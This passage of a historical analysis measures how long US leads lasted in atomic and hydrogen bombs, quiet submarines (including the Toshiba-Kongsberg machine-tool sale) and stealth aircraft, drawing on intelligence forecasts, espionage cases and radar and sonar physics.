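The CIA's analysts relied too heavily on prewar geological surveys. In January 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in East Germany, reported that the works was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which was useful for producing uranium metal. The United States made three to five tons a year. With that much calcium, the Soviets could have been producing up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts decided this was impossible because the surveys indicated that the Soviets had too little ore. But the surveys had missed large deposits, including the ones in East Germany that supplied much of the early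 program.

One CIA report came close to predicting the date of the first Soviet test. In June 1947 its analysts assumed, as a worst case, that the Soviets had just started a small reactor and would now advance as fast as the Americans had, which made January 1950 the earliest possible date. The Soviets did take about as long to get from their first reactor to their first test, 32 months compared with 31 for the Americans, but their reactor had been running since December 1946. The agency kept calling mid-1953 the most probable date, including in a report it sent out five days before the test.

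Gordin also blames vague milestones. "Five years" was a popular answer in 1945 and still was in 1948. Forecasters seldom said whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile, and those who agreed on the number often had different milestones in mind.

### How much time the spies saved

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to the Los Alamos weapons laboratory with the British team in August 1944 and stayed until June 1946. In June 1945 he gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The physicist Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass passed on more information about it. The first Soviet bomb was essentially a copy of the one the Americans dropped on Nagasaki.

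*Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report for the US Congress by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, concluded that Fuchs and three others had saved the Soviets at least 18 months. One of the three, Bruno Pontecorvo, had fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, but the committee had no proof that he had spied before then. Later estimates are similar. Ord gives one to two years as the usual range, and History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites six months to two years for Fuchs alone. Georgy Flerov, a physicist on the Soviet project, said one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017).

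The people who knew most about the Soviet bomb project also had reasons to slant their accounts. In the 1990s some retired Soviet intelligence officers took credit for the bomb, and the scientists angrily published documents to show how much they had done themselves. The scientists have a good case. They checked everything Fuchs sent because they could not be sure he was reliable, and spies could not supply them with plutonium.

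The bomb design could have saved only limited time, because it was useless without plutonium, and the reactor that made the plutonium started only in June 1948, fourteen months before the test. An earlier tip may have mattered more. In March 1943, spies told the Soviets that a reactor could produce plutonium for a bomb, which they might otherwise have learned only in August 1945. The historian Richard Rhodes bases his estimate of two years mainly on this tip. But the Soviet project was too small until Hiroshima to make full use of that head start.

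Other sources of help were perhaps as valuable. Soviet scientists searching Germany in 1945 found 100 tons of uranium oxide, and Kurchatov said it saved a year in building the first reactor. The US government published a long account of the Manhattan Project, the Smyth Report, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Every government had already learned from Hiroshima the most important fact, that the enormous expense would produce a working weapon.

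If the spies saved the Soviets 18 months, without them the first Soviet test would have come in early 1951. Szilard, Bethe and Seitz predicted a date close to that, and British intelligence forecast January 1951. These forecasts may have been about right for a Soviet Union without spies in Los Alamos.

### Which test counts as a hydrogen bomb

The American test of November 1, 1952, code-named Mike, had the force of more than 10 million tons of TNT (10 megatons). It was the first test of a two-stage bomb, in which an atomic bomb sets off a separate fusion stage. But the device weighed about 80 tons, too much for any aircraft to carry.

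On August 12, 1953, the Soviets exploded a 400-kiloton bomb, 20 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb. It weighed about 4.5 tons, and an aircraft could have dropped it. Four days earlier, the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, had declared that the United States had no monopoly on the hydrogen bomb. American experts analyzed the fallout and concluded that the bomb was a single-stage device, which Bethe later called a glorified version of an atomic bomb. The Soviets tested a 1.6-megaton two-stage bomb on November 22, 1955.

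| What counts | American test | Soviet test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first test of anything its makers called a hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | August 1953 | 9 months |
| A two-stage bomb | November 1952 | November 1955 | 3 years |
| A two-stage bomb that an aircraft could carry | Spring 1954 | November 1955 | About 20 months |
| Any hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry | Spring 1954 | August 1953 | Minus 7 months |

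The United States led by three years or the Soviet Union led by seven months, depending on the row. Wellerstein and Geist argue in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (2017) that American dismissals of the 1953 Soviet bomb were partly political. Americans were using the date of the first true Soviet hydrogen bomb as evidence in a dispute over whether their government should have started its own program sooner. Critics of the 1953 bomb note that only about 20 percent of its energy came from fusion, but the proportion in the American Mike device was about the same. J. Carson Mark, an American weapons designer, saw no reason not to call the Soviet device a hydrogen bomb.

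The better reason for treating the 1953 bomb as a lesser weapon is that its design left little room for a larger yield. Designers can make a two-stage bomb almost as powerful as they like, but by mid-1954 the Soviets had found that their single-stage design would be hard to push past a megaton at a reasonable cost in a bomb their aircraft could carry. The Americans had also dropped a 500-kiloton atomic bomb from an aircraft in November 1952, so the Soviet test showed no destructive power that the United States lacked. The 20-month figure is the most useful for military purposes because it compares weapons of the same kind that both sides could deliver.

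Three more countries followed. Britain was an ally and not a rival, but its dates help to show what sets the pace.

| Country | First atomic test | First hydrogen bomb test | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1952 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 1953 or 1955 | 4 or 6 |
| Britain | 1952 | 1957 | 5 |
| China | 1964 | 1967 | 3 |
| France | 1960 | 1968 | 8 |

China tested an atomic bomb four years after France but had a hydrogen bomb first. Britain decided to build a hydrogen bomb only in July 1954, according to *John Ward* (2020), a memoir of a physicist who worked on it, and succeeded three years later. The time since the first American hydrogen bomb test, 15 years for China and 16 for France, is therefore a poor measure of how hard the weapon was to build.

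### Whether the Soviets found it themselves

Fuchs told the Soviets what Los Alamos believed about hydrogen bombs in 1946, and most of it was wrong. In 1950 American scientists found that the design they had favored would not work. Bethe wrote in a secret 1952 history that the Soviets would have wasted their effort if they had followed it. Edward Teller, the chief American advocate of the hydrogen bomb, replied that Fuchs had also worked on an idea closer to the successful one. Both men had a stake in whether Fuchs's information was valuable. If it was, the opponents of Teller's program, above all the former Los Alamos director J. Robert Oppenheimer, had let the Soviets catch up.

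Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, suggest that the Americans gave the secret away by testing the bomb. Fallout from the Mike test drifted around the world, and a skilled laboratory could have learned from it how the bomb worked. Bethe told them he would have expected the Soviets to need about three years to analyze the debris and build their own bomb. He also said British scientists had told him in 1960 that they got the idea from debris the Americans had shared with them from the 1955 Soviet test.

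Fallout analysis was therefore possible, but Hirsch and Mathews have no direct evidence that the Soviets learned the secret this way. Soviet documents released since then suggest that they worked it out independently. In January 1954 the physicists Andrei Sakharov and Yakov Zeldovich wrote a short memo in which they seem to develop the two-stage idea from the 1953 bomb. Wellerstein and Geist add that even after the Soviets had a two-stage design, they were unsure whether American bombs worked on the same principle. That would be odd if they had taken the idea from an American document or from American fallout. Sakharov also later became a famous dissident, and the security services would have had good reason to reveal it if his greatest invention had been stolen.

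A 2008 book claimed that an unidentified spy at Los Alamos had passed the hydrogen bomb idea to the Soviets. Historians called the case sketchy, according to Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008).

The Soviets probably matched the hydrogen bomb faster than the atomic bomb because they already had a serious program when the Americans tested Mike. They had started from a different bomb and settled on its main ideas by 1949, three years before Mike. They therefore did not have to repeat the series of accidents that led the Americans to their design. Bethe's best argument against independent discovery was that another country was unlikely to repeat those accidents. Germany had a similar head start when Britain began *Dreadnought*, since it already had a design for an all-big-gun battleship.

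### Why the monopoly bought so little

The atomic monopoly had little effect on Soviet behavior. Stalin kept control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in 1948. He also rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, which he suspected was a way to make the monopoly permanent. According to Holloway, whose book Peierls was reviewing, Stalin feared in 1945 that Washington would use the bomb to dictate the postwar settlement, not that it would attack. The best way to resist was to look unimpressed, so Stalin said publicly that atomic bombs could not decide a war.

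That was not entirely a bluff. As late as 1948 the United States had fewer than 100 bombs, each about as powerful as those it had used on Japan. Its main atomic bomber, the B-29, was a slow propeller aircraft, and from 1949 it would have had to get past the MiG-15. The Americans had no agents in the Soviet Union and did not know where many of the important targets were. They could have destroyed several cities, but the Soviet army might then have overrun Western Europe.

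The monopoly was more useful for defense. According to Brow, it let the United States send soldiers home and return factories to civilian work while offsetting the much larger Soviet army. It also gave American leaders the confidence to stay committed to Europe. Those were large benefits, but they came from deterring an attack Stalin may never have planned. Holloway found no Soviet plans for an unprovoked invasion of Western Europe.

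Some senior American officials wanted to preserve the monopoly by force, with preventive strikes on any country that tried to build a bomb. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked at Los Alamos, argued for attacking the Soviet Union. He believed war was certain once the Soviets had an arsenal, and that an early war would kill fewer people than a later one. The government rejected preventive strikes.

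Von Neumann's case for a preventive attack required war to be nearly certain. The Cold War's forty years without a nuclear war are some evidence that it was not, though his defenders can answer that this was luck, and nobody can calculate how much luck it took. A stronger objection is that an attack in 1948 would probably not have disarmed the Soviet Union, so it would have started the war it was supposed to prevent. Most Americans also would not have accepted killing hundreds of thousands of civilians in a country that had not attacked them.

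Bad forecasts also made the monopoly harder to exploit. A government that expected to keep it until 1953 had no reason to hurry in 1948, and a plan to strike in 1951 would have come two years too late. The Soviets understood the danger of this period. In 1947 Molotov, the foreign minister, hinted that the bomb was no longer a secret, which might make an attacker hesitate. The Soviets did not announce their 1949 test, perhaps because they needed time to build more bombs, and Truman made it public instead.

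American superiority lasted much longer than the monopoly. In 1960, eleven years after the first Soviet test, the United States had 3,127 strategic warheads, nearly nine times the Soviet Union's 354, according to figures Brow cites. But Brow also asks how many warheads a country needs before it stops being at a disadvantage, and 354 could have destroyed most large American cities if enough had arrived. The United States had few bombs during its monopoly, and by the time it had thousands, the Soviet Union could strike back.

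### Length on the four clocks

The demonstration lag for the atomic bomb was four years and one month. For the hydrogen bomb it was three years if only a two-stage bomb counts, or nine months if the 1953 test is included.

The lags between American and Soviet fielding are less certain, because the Soviets kept their first nuclear units secret. For the atomic bomb, the lag was at least four years, since the Americans had a unit that could drop one in August 1945 and the Soviets had no bomb until August 1949. For two-stage hydrogen bombs, the best available proxy for the fielding lag is the 20 months between the two countries' tests of deliverable versions.

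The parity lag for nuclear weapons as a whole was more than 15 years if parity means matching American numbers. It was shorter if parity means having enough warheads to deter an American attack, which the Soviets probably had sometime in the 1950s.

The hydrogen bomb has no neutralization lag. The atomic bomb's lag began in 1945 and has not ended, because no defense has removed most of the advantage. The Soviets reduced the bomb's value to the United States by building their own.

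## Quiet submarines and the Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

Light and radar hardly penetrate seawater, so navies find submerged submarines mainly by listening for them. The United States put its first quiet nuclear submarine into service in 1961. The Soviet Union had nothing comparable until the late 1970s, and its submarines became nearly as quiet as the best American ones only in the mid-1980s.

In 1987 American officials blamed quieter Soviet submarines on eight machine tools that a Toshiba subsidiary had sold illegally, some of them with controllers from the Norwegian company Kongsberg. The dates are mostly inconsistent with this explanation, although the machines probably helped later.

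### How navies hear submarines

A passive sonar only listens, so it doesn't reveal the submarine carrying it. It picks up tonals, the fixed-frequency sounds made by pumps, generators and gears. It also picks up noise spread across many frequencies, which comes from water flowing over the hull and from cavitation, in which a fast propeller lowers the water pressure around its blades until bubbles form and collapse. The propeller also produces a tonal as its blades cut through the uneven wake of the hull and fins.

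Tonals, the steady single-frequency sounds made by machinery such as pumps, are the easiest sounds to detect from far away. Cote (2003), in *The Third Battle*, explains that background noise at any one frequency averages out over time to a steady level, and a submarine's pump humming at that frequency raises the average. A sonar that splits sound into narrow bands can detect this rise even when the submarine's total noise is too faint to stand out from the sea.

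Low-frequency sound travels farthest, but telling where it comes from takes a long row of microphones. A 50-hertz hum has a wavelength of about 30 meters in seawater. The US Navy's seabed listening network, SOSUS, used rows 1,000 feet (about 300 meters) long. The navy laid a test array in the Bahamas in 1951 and had covered both American coasts and Hawaii by 1958. In good conditions SOSUS could detect a submarine across an entire ocean, but aircraft or other submarines then had to search a large area for it.

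### The American lead

Early nuclear submarines were easy for this network to detect. A diesel submarine running on its batteries is very quiet, but a nuclear submarine's cooling pumps make noise all the time, and the gears between its turbine and propeller make noise whenever it moves.

One American submarine, *Tullibee*, used an electric motor instead of the gears, but it could barely reach 20 knots. The designers of *Thresher*, which entered service in 1961, kept the gears and put the machinery on a flexible mount, called a raft, that stopped vibrations from reaching the hull. The raft made the submarine larger, more expensive and a few knots slower, and the pipes carrying high-pressure seawater had to be flexible. Every later American class descended from *Thresher*.

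A good design did not guarantee a quiet submarine. *Gurnard*, a later boat, was surprisingly noisy. The navy found no flaw in the design and traced the noise to many small imperfections in parts from suppliers, so it had to impose strict and costly quality control on suppliers and shipyards.

A quiet submarine can also detect other vessels more easily, because its own noise interferes less with its sonar. American crews could therefore follow Soviet submarines for weeks. In 1972 *Guardfish* trailed a Soviet missile submarine from May 12 to June 6. Cote calls 1960 to 1980 the US Navy's "happy time."

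American experts had expected the US monopoly on quiet submarines to end much sooner. Most forecasters overestimated how long the atomic monopoly would last, but naval analysts predicted quiet Soviet submarines for about twenty years before any appeared. They staked their reputations on the prediction that the Delta-class missile submarines would be quiet, but the ones that went to sea in 1976 were noisy. They then underestimated the Victor III, a Soviet attack submarine first deployed in 1978. The US Navy did not realize how quiet it was until 1981.

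### What the Walker ring revealed

John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s and later recruited members of his family. The FBI arrested him in 1985. According to *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel 1989), the ring's material let Moscow read secret messages about submarine tactics and learn that the Americans could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise.

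The Soviet navy could respond to some of this without new technology. During the 1970s it shifted its exercises from operating in distant oceans to protecting its missile submarines in waters close to home, from which the Delta's longer-range missiles could still reach the United States. American naval intelligence did not understand the change until the Walker case.

Walker could tell the Soviets that their submarines were too noisy, but making them quieter was much harder and required better machinery. The Soviet navy also had trouble getting shipyards to accept the cost, because the yards belonged to other powerful ministries.

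The National Interest's *Russia's Victor III* says some naval circles supposedly called the Victor III the "Walker" submarine. The submarine appeared about ten years after John Walker began spying for the Soviets, so his information could have prompted them to make it quieter. But American analysts had expected the Soviets to quiet their submarines anyway, and the nickname is not evidence that his spying was the reason they did.

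In 1984 the head of the US Navy, Admiral James Watkins, told Congress that low-frequency sonar towed behind a ship or submarine had detected the Victor III every time. He mentioned the tone from its propeller blades. Cote infers that the Soviets had by then put their machinery on rafts, as the Americans had done with *Thresher*, and that the propeller was now easier to hear than the machinery.

### The sale

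One way to quiet a propeller is to sweep its blades back in a curve, so that each blade enters the wake gradually. To cut such a shape accurately, a milling machine has to move its cutter in several directions at once. Engineers call each independent movement an axis.

The Western allies restricted exports to communist countries through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, whose members included Japan and most of NATO. CoCom barred the sale of milling machines with more than two axes to those countries.

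In 1980 Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organization with KGB connections, approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, which was just over half owned by Toshiba. Under contracts signed in 1981, Toshiba Machine supplied four nine-axis milling machines. Kongsberg's trading arm supplied the computers that controlled the machines and software for designing propellers.

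The four machines cost $17.4 million in total. Each was two stories high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape propellers 30 feet across, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that they were a simpler two-axis model for an electric utility in Leningrad. In 1983 the company sold the Soviets four five-axis machines, disguised as drilling machines, for another $10.7 million. Lawyers hired by Toshiba to investigate found that Toshiba Machine's top management had knowingly authorized the illegal sales, The Christian Science Monitor reported.

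The Soviets bought training and support as well as hardware. The first contract included five years of service and spare parts. Engineers from Japan and Norway made six trips over eighteen months to install the nine-axis machines, and Soviet engineers visited Japan four times to inspect them. Kazuo Kumagai ran Wako Koeki's Moscow office and interpreted for the Toshiba engineers. He said Soviet technicians watched two of the machines being installed at Leningrad's Baltic Shipyard by day, repeated the work at a nearby site at night, and came back exhausted the next morning.

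### Exposure and punishment

CoCom was poorly equipped to stop the sale. It was not based on a treaty, had about a dozen permanent staff, and left enforcement to each member government. Japanese officials did not notice that the machines Toshiba shipped differed from those on the license.

Japanese and American officials disagreed about how the sale was discovered. The Japanese said Kumagai had written to CoCom, while Pentagon officials said they had deduced the sale from a series of clues. The story became public in the spring of 1987.

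In July, members of Congress smashed Toshiba electronics with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. The Senate had just voted 92 to 5 to ban Toshiba's imports, but the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Enlists Unlikely Allies in Battle* reported that American companies feared heavy losses from a ban. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan said it believed that U.S. proposals* (1988), congressional negotiators settled that year on milder penalties, which would bar Toshiba from government contracts for three years and keep only Toshiba Machine out of the American market. Kongsberg had some protection because the US military wanted its Penguin missiles.

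Japan banned Toshiba Machine from trading with communist countries for a year, which may have cost it more than $100 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reports that the criminal penalties were only a fine of about $15,700 and suspended sentences for two executives. It was too late to prosecute them for selling the machines, so the court convicted them over parts and software they supplied afterward. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager.

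Both governments also tightened their export controls. According to the US National Academies, before 1987 Japan's trade ministry could restrict exports only for economic reasons. New amendments allowed it to consider international security.

### Whether the machines made the submarines quiet

Officials and politicians put the damage in the billions of dollars. According to a secret US intelligence assessment, described by a Pentagon source in The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale*, the Soviets had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and the United States would have to spend $25–30 billion over 15 to 20 years to offset this. *The Return of Export Controls* (Bown 2023) cites an estimate of $8 billion for new ways to track submarines. King's College London reports claims ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion.

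Estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred are not much use. Also, the cost of finding quieter submarines measures the damage from the sale only if the sale made them quieter, and many of the improvements came too early to have resulted from it.

| Date | Soviet submarines | Toshiba's machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | First Victor III deployed | |
| 1981 | US Navy realizes how quiet the Victor III is | Contracts for the nine-axis machines |
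| December 1983 | | Two nine-axis machines installed |
| Mid-1984 | Akula launched by this date | |
| Fall 1984 | | Nine-axis machines fully tested |
| Late 1984 | | All the five-axis machines working |

The Victor III was already quiet before the Soviets ordered the machines, so the machines cannot explain its quietness. The case of the Akula, a later attack submarine, is less clear. *Jane's Fighting Ships* gives its launch date, and Kumagai gives the date for testing the nine-axis machines. Norman Polmar, an American naval analyst, concluded from this timing that the machines were "highly unlikely" to have made the Akula quieter.

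The National Interest's *Russia's Akula-Class Submarines Were Stealth Sharks (Thanks to Japan)* puts the Akula's launch in 1985, which would have left time to use the new machines. A shipyard can also replace a propeller after launch. But in February 1985 an American admiral told the Senate that the Akula was about as quiet as all but the latest American attack submarines. He may have been relying partly on a forecast, but his testimony fits the earlier date better.

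It is also unclear which machines cut submarine propellers. Kumagai said two of the nine-axis machines went to a yard that built only surface ships, and he believed the other two went to a nearby submarine yard. By June 1987 American officials thought the Soviets were using the five-axis machines for submarines and the nine-axis ones for aircraft carriers. If so, the machines used for submarines arrived even later.

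A report by Toshiba's lawyers said that Toshiba workers had seen French propeller-milling machines in the Soviet Union in 1983. In response, an American official insisted in the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* that Soviet submarines had become silent only after the Toshiba machines arrived. That claim is hard to reconcile with the US Navy's experience of the Victor III. Toshiba had an obvious motive for blaming someone else, but later investigations found that Kongsberg had been working since the early 1970s with French, German, Italian and British toolmakers to sell the Soviets potentially dangerous equipment. Western machines could therefore have helped with the Victor III, even though Toshiba's did not.

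The best argument that the Toshiba sale mattered concerns later submarines. IUSSCAA, an association of SOSUS veterans, quotes a Russian expert who says that Soviet industry became about ten times as accurate in making gears, shafts and propellers during the 1980s, and who links this to the quieter Delta IV missile submarine. Toshiba's propeller mills would not explain the better gears, so they can account for only part of the improvement. Cote does think the mills enabled the Soviets to make swept-back propellers. Polmar also expected the mills to help the Soviets produce good propellers faster and more cheaply, and possibly make them quieter.

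The Soviets had known for years that the Americans could hear their propellers, but they still needed machines that could cut quieter ones. They could use the machines because they already had experienced engineers and shipyards, part of what economists call absorptive capacity. American export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment are similarly meant to withhold hardware that a rival needs, and Bown uses the Toshiba case to argue that these controls will fail without allied cooperation.

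### Length on the four clocks

The fielding lag was about 17 years, from *Thresher* in 1961 to the Victor III in 1978. The demonstration lag cannot be measured separately, because neither navy published its noise trials.

The parity lag was about 23 years, from 1961 to 1984, if the first Akula counts as comparable. It was longer if parity requires a useful number of comparable submarines, since most Soviet submarines were still noisier than American ones in the late 1980s. By that stricter definition, the full lag is unknown because the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, before reaching parity. Any similar figure for China would depend on noise measurements that navies keep secret.

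No countermeasure removed most of the American advantage during the Cold War, so the neutralization lag never ended. The Soviets kept missile submarines near home, beyond the main listening barriers, but American submarines could follow them there. The Soviets narrowed the gap mainly by imitation, making their own submarines quieter.

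## Stealth aircraft: a lead of about three decades

A stealth aircraft reflects so little energy back to an enemy radar that the radar detects it only at short range. The United States put the first one, the F-117, into service in 1983. China was the first rival to field one, the J-20 fighter, in 2017, and Russia followed with the Su-57 in 2020.

The United States led China in stealth aircraft by 34 years. But it built the F-117 to fight the Soviet Union, which collapsed eight years into that period. The lead lasted so long partly because stealth is hard to copy and partly because no one else was in a position to try.

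### Shape, coating and the fourth root

A radar sends out radio pulses and detects their echoes. An aircraft's radar cross-section measures how strongly it reflects those pulses. It equals the cross-sectional area of a metal ball that would return an equally strong echo.

Most of the reduction in a stealth aircraft's radar return comes from its shape. A flat panel reflects a radar pulse as a mirror reflects light, so a tilted panel sends the pulse away from the radar. Right-angled corners and engine fan blades send it straight back, so designers slant the tail fins, bury the engines and carry the bombs inside. Coatings turn some of the remaining energy into heat.

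Even a large reduction in an aircraft's radar echo shortens detection range by a much smaller factor. The pulse spreads out on its way to the aircraft, weakening with the square of the distance, and the echo does the same on its way back. If the radar cross-section is σ and the distance is R, the strength of the returning echo is proportional to σ/R⁴. A given radar's maximum detection range is therefore proportional to the fourth root of σ.

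Suppose a radar can detect an ordinary fighter, with a radar cross-section of 10 square meters, at 200 kilometers, and the fighter flies toward it at 900 kilometers an hour.

| Radar cross-section | Detection range | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m² | 200 km | 13 minutes |
| 1 m² | 112 km | 7.5 minutes |
| 0.001 m² | 20 km | 80 seconds |

Cutting an aircraft's radar cross-section tenfold shortens the range at which radar can detect it by only 44 percent. The CIA's *Soviet Work on Radar Cross Section Reduction* (1984) predicted that the Soviets would achieve about a tenfold cut, as seen from the front, by putting absorbent materials on existing aircraft. Shortening the range tenfold requires a 10,000-fold cut, which adding a coating to an old design will not achieve.

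But a designer who manages it opens large gaps in the defense. Radars 200 kilometers apart that cover the whole border against an ordinary fighter would leave gaps of 160 kilometers between them against a stealthy one. To restore the old range through power alone, the defender would need 10,000 times the transmitting power.

### A theory published in Moscow

Some of the mathematics behind stealth came from Pyotr Ufimtsev, a scientist at the Moscow Institute of Radio Engineering. He worked out how to calculate the waves that scatter from an object's edges, which earlier methods handled badly. The Soviets published his work openly. MiGFlug's *The Soviet Scientist Who Accidentally Gave America Stealth* dates it to 1962, while Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's secret Skunk Works design office, gave 1966 in his memoirs.

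Denys Overholser, an engineer at Lockheed, used the theory in a computer program that predicted the radar echo from a shape made of flat panels. Computers of the 1970s could not do the calculations for curved surfaces, so the F-117 was built with flat facets. The B-2 bomber, designed later with faster computers, has smooth curves.

Ufimtsev supplied a way to calculate radar echoes, but Lockheed still had to make a very unaerodynamic aircraft fly. The Moscow Times' *Soviet Scientist Unlocked the Secret of Stealth* is therefore too generous in crediting Russian science with inventing the technology. Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, Rich's predecessor, thought the aircraft would never fly. According to Gilli and Gilli, the F-117 "could not even taxi straight" without flight-control software that had taken dozens of people more than twenty years to develop.

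Soviet aircraft designers had the same theory but did not use it. Ufimtsev later said that the senior ones were "absolutely uninterested." In 1984 the CIA judged that the Soviets understood the theory as well as the Americans did, but felt certain that they had run no stealth program in the 1970s. The Soviet lag was therefore not due to ignorance of the physics.

### The American lead

Lockheed's first stealth prototype flew in December 1977. The Soviets could learn about the technology from public sources. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Invisible Airplane Issue* reports that on August 22, 1980, after a series of leaks, Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced at a press conference that the United States could build aircraft that existing air defenses could not successfully intercept. Soviet military writers also followed the trade press and frequently cited one journalist, Bill Sweetman,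 according to a 1988 CIA memo described in The National Interest's *Desperate for Intel, the Soviets Carefully Read One Western Reporter*.

The F-117 entered service in secret in October 1983 and flew only at night until the Pentagon revealed it in November 1988. In the 1991 Gulf War it flew about 1,300 sorties against Iraq without a loss. The B-2 was ready for combat in 1997, the F-22 fighter in 2005, and the F-35, which the United States also sells to allies, in 2015.

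American analysts expected the Soviets to respond quickly. In 1984 the CIA thought they had probably stepped up their research already, and that a program could be well along before anyone noticed. Two years later, the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet 'Stealth' Plane Believed Spotted* reported a newsletter's claim that satellites had photographed a prototype stealth fighter, but no such fighter entered service.

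Russia first flew the Su-57 in January 2010 and received its first production aircraft in December 2020. It has built few since, and they are probably the least stealthy of the new fighters. Warrior Maven's *China vs Russia J-20 Stealth Fighter vs Su-57* lists features that reflect radar strongly, including the engine inlets and a sensor ball in front of the cockpit, and concludes that the designers chose not to prioritize stealth.

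### China's twenty years

The J-20 first appeared in public in January 2011. One American analyst, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *China stealth jet is no reason to boost U.S. defense spending* (2011), thought it could be superior to the F-22 in some respects and decisively superior to the F-35. Eight years later, Gilli and Gilli came to nearly the opposite conclusion, using the J-20 as their main evidence that states can no longer copy the best weapons quickly.

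China had money and much stolen information. Its military spending rose from $23 billion in 1991 to $228 billion in 2017. Gilli and Gilli report that Chinese hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and accessed about fifty terabytes of data, including designs of stealth fighters. They add that China obtained the wreck of an F-117 shot down over Serbia. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, later admitted to helping steal American military aircraft data. The National Interest's *Stolen Secrets* links changes in the J-20's design to stolen information, but notes that specialists still dispute the link and that the aircraft is not a direct copy of the F-22.

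Even so, the J-20 fell short when it entered service in 2017. It lacked its planned engines, and its sides and rear reflected too much radar. Chinese media reported trouble with its flight-control software, and anonymous Chinese sources said the air force had rushed it into service because of tension in the South China Sea. It also wasn't especially cheap. Gilli and Gilli cite a price of $100–120 million, against $143 million for an F-22. They put the saving at 14 to 20 percent, although those prices give 16 to 30 percent.

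As with jet engines, they attribute the lead to tacit knowledge. Three screw heads standing less than an eighth of an inch above the skin can spoil an aircraft's stealth. The knowledge of how to build to that standard is also spread among more people than a spy could recruit. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35. Even the United States could not easily resume production of the F-22 after stopping in 2011. Six years later, the air force found that restarting would cost about $10 billion.

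Some of this evidence is thin. Gilli and Gilli had little information about the J-20's radar or the software that combines data from its sensors. They inferred that both were poor from reported trouble with the flight-control software, which is easier to write. They also treat the J-20's canards, small wings near the nose, as a sign of bad design because canards increase the radar reflection from the front, but the designers may have accepted a larger reflection in return for agility.

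Imitation probably saved China a good deal of time on the J-20, because China took about as long as the United States did on the F-22 despite starting with much less experience. Gilli and Gilli argue that it saved no time, since both aircraft took about twenty years from the start of the program to service. But the United States had built several generations of advanced fighters before it began the F-22, whereas China in the late 1990s had experience only with Soviet designs of the 1950s and 1960s.

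### The argument since 2019

Michael Horowitz, the political scientist behind adoption-capacity theory, and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the article in the same journal, and Gilli and Gilli answered them there in *Correspondence* (2019). Horowitz had written in earlier work that copying a specific technology is not the difficult part, and had warned that rivals could find military technology increasingly "lootable" as militaries rely more on commercial technology. Gilli and Gilli think stealth is a poor candidate for looting because it has almost no civilian use and a carmaker's skills do not transfer to it.

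Robert Farley, another critic, accepted that China trailed the United States in stealth but pointed out that it was ahead of everyone else. Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat that no foreign aircraft yet matched the B-2 or F-22. Both statements were true in 2019, but Farley's is a problem for the theory because Russia fell behind China despite having far more experience of designing fighters.

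Gilli and Gilli predicted that China could not catch up in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost, and the J-20's history supports this. Their bolder prediction, that China would not erode American superiority in advanced weapons "any time soon," has held up less well for stealth fighters. China has built far more J-20s than the United States built F-22s, according to National Security Journal. Estimates from 2025 put the J-20 fleet at around 300, compared with fewer than 200 F-22s. China also unveiled a second stealth fighter, the J-35, in 2024. The United States and its allies still have far more stealth fighters in total, with more than 1,200 F-35s delivered by the end of 2025.

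The J-20's quality is harder to judge because it has never been in combat. Gargagliano (2025) argues in *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* that Russia and China cannot test their designs against proven stealth aircraft, as the Americans can. That probably slows their progress. But China can measure the J-20's radar reflections on a test range and fly it against its own modern radars, so a lack of American opponents does not show that the aircraft is poor. The evidence available in 2026 suggests that the gap is much smaller than it was in 2019, but nobody outside the American and Chinese air forces can say how small.

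### Countermeasures

A defender can also try to detect stealth aircraft without building any, for example by using radar with longer waves. Shaping works best when the parts of the aircraft are much larger than the wavelength. The radars that guide missiles use waves a few centimeters long, but waves of a meter or two are closer to the size of a tail fin. At those wavelengths, the fin scatters energy in many directions whatever its angle, and thin coatings absorb less of it.

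Long waves are bad at fixing a position, however. The width of a radar beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. At a distance of 100 kilometers, a two-meter wave from a ten-meter antenna gives a beam 20 kilometers wide, while a three-centimeter wave from a one-meter antenna gives one 3 kilometers wide. Low-frequency radar can be used to point other sensors at the right area, but it usually can't aim the missile.

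On March 27, 1999, during NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, a Serbian battery shot down an F-117 with a missile of 1960s design. The crew first found the aircraft with an old low-frequency radar, at a range of about 25 kilometers by the commander's account, then switched on the guidance radar for a few seconds when it was closer. The Americans had made the crew's job easier by sending F-117s along similar routes night after night. Stealth had shortened the range at which the battery could detect the aircraft, as the fourth-root rule predicts, but the F-117 flew within that shorter range. NATO flew more than 38,000 sorties in the campaign and lost no other stealth aircraft, so the skilled crew's success was not a general answer to stealth.

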